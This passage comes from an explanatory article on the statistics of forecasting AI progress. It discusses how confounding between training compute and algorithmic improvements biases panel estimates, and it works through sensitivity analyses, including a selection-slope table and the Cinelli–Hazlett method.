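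Random assignment makes the estimated effect of getting one model instead of another credible, because workers with GPT-5 didn't differ systematically from those with Llama 2. But nobody randomized how much compute went into each model. GPT-5 had better algorithms as well as more compute, so estimates of how much each contributed are confounded in the same way as in an ordinary panel. Recruiting more workers would make the estimate of each model's usefulness more precise, but it wouldn't increase the number of models being compared.

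Merali estimated the effect of compute without controlling for the date, then subtracted it from the total yearly gain. This method also attributes to compute some of the gain from newer algorithms, as the pooled slope in Ho and colleagues' paper does, so the 56% is likely to be too high.

Randomly assigning workers the 8-, 70- or 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would fix this, because the models share nearly the same recipe and differ mainly in compute. The trial would estimate how extra compute affects workers, at least for that family.

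The trials also show that it matters which outcome is forecast. When models worked alone, ten times more training compute raised the quality of their output by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When people worked with the models, quality stayed at about 4.3 whichever model they used. A forecast based on a panel of benchmark scores could predict the improvement in the models' own output and still miss the lack of improvement when people used them.

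### How much confounding would change the forecast?

When no correction is convincing, an analyst can calculate how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Whitfill's bias formula makes it straightforward. If a panel gives a return of 0.8 and a yearly algorithmic gain of 0.30, and the selection slope is s, the true values are

$$r = \frac{0.8}{1+s}, \qquad g = 0.78 - 0.6\,r$$

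The table shows what this means for a score that starts at 50% and has two years to improve with compute frozen.

| Selection slope s | Algorithms at a lab with ten times the trend level of compute | True return | Score after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.38 | Worth 0.4 times the usual compute | 1.30 | 50% |
| −0.25 | Worth 0.6 times | 1.07 | 57% |
| 0 | As good as usual | 0.80 | 65% |
| 0.35 | Worth 2.2 times | 0.59 | 70% |
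| 0.60 | Worth 4 times | 0.50 | 72% |
| 1.00 | Worth 10 times | 0.40 | 75% |

A forecast that the score stays below 70% holds unless the slope is above 0.35. The claim that freezing compute slows progress at all is much more robust, because the score would reach 83% on the old trend, and no finite positive slope raises the forecast under frozen compute to that level.

Whether a slope of 0.35 is plausible depends on how much models differ in efficiency and compute. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models, and the gaps they report imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude in efficiency and 0.9 to 1.0 in compute, if both are normally distributed. A slope of 0.35 would then require a correlation of about 0.5 between the two, which is strong but not absurd. This estimate is rough because errors in recorded compute inflate the spread in efficiency, while leaving out differences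 between developers reduces it.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a more general method in 2020 that doesn't need a model of how labs behave. It calculates how much of the remaining variation in both compute and results a hidden factor would have to explain to change the estimate by a given amount. The next table shows how strong the factor must be to reduce the return from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier collinearity example, where the error in the results is 0.4.

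| Typical distance of compute from its trend | Share of the remaining variation the hidden factor must explain |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 52% |
| Twofold | 20% |
| 1.26-fold | 7% |

Estimates from a panel of similar frontier models are therefore fragile as well as imprecise. A hidden factor that explains 7% of the variation could easily go unnoticed, and adding more models wouldn't raise that threshold. In Mertens and colleagues' panel, differences between developers alone account for at least 14% of the variation in scores.

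Analysts should vary confounding and measurement error together, because the two can cancel out. In the earlier example, errors in recorded compute shrink the estimated return to 64% of its true value, and a selection slope of 0.56 would bring it back to the true value of 0.8. Correcting only the measurement error would then raise the estimate to 1.25 and make the forecast worse.
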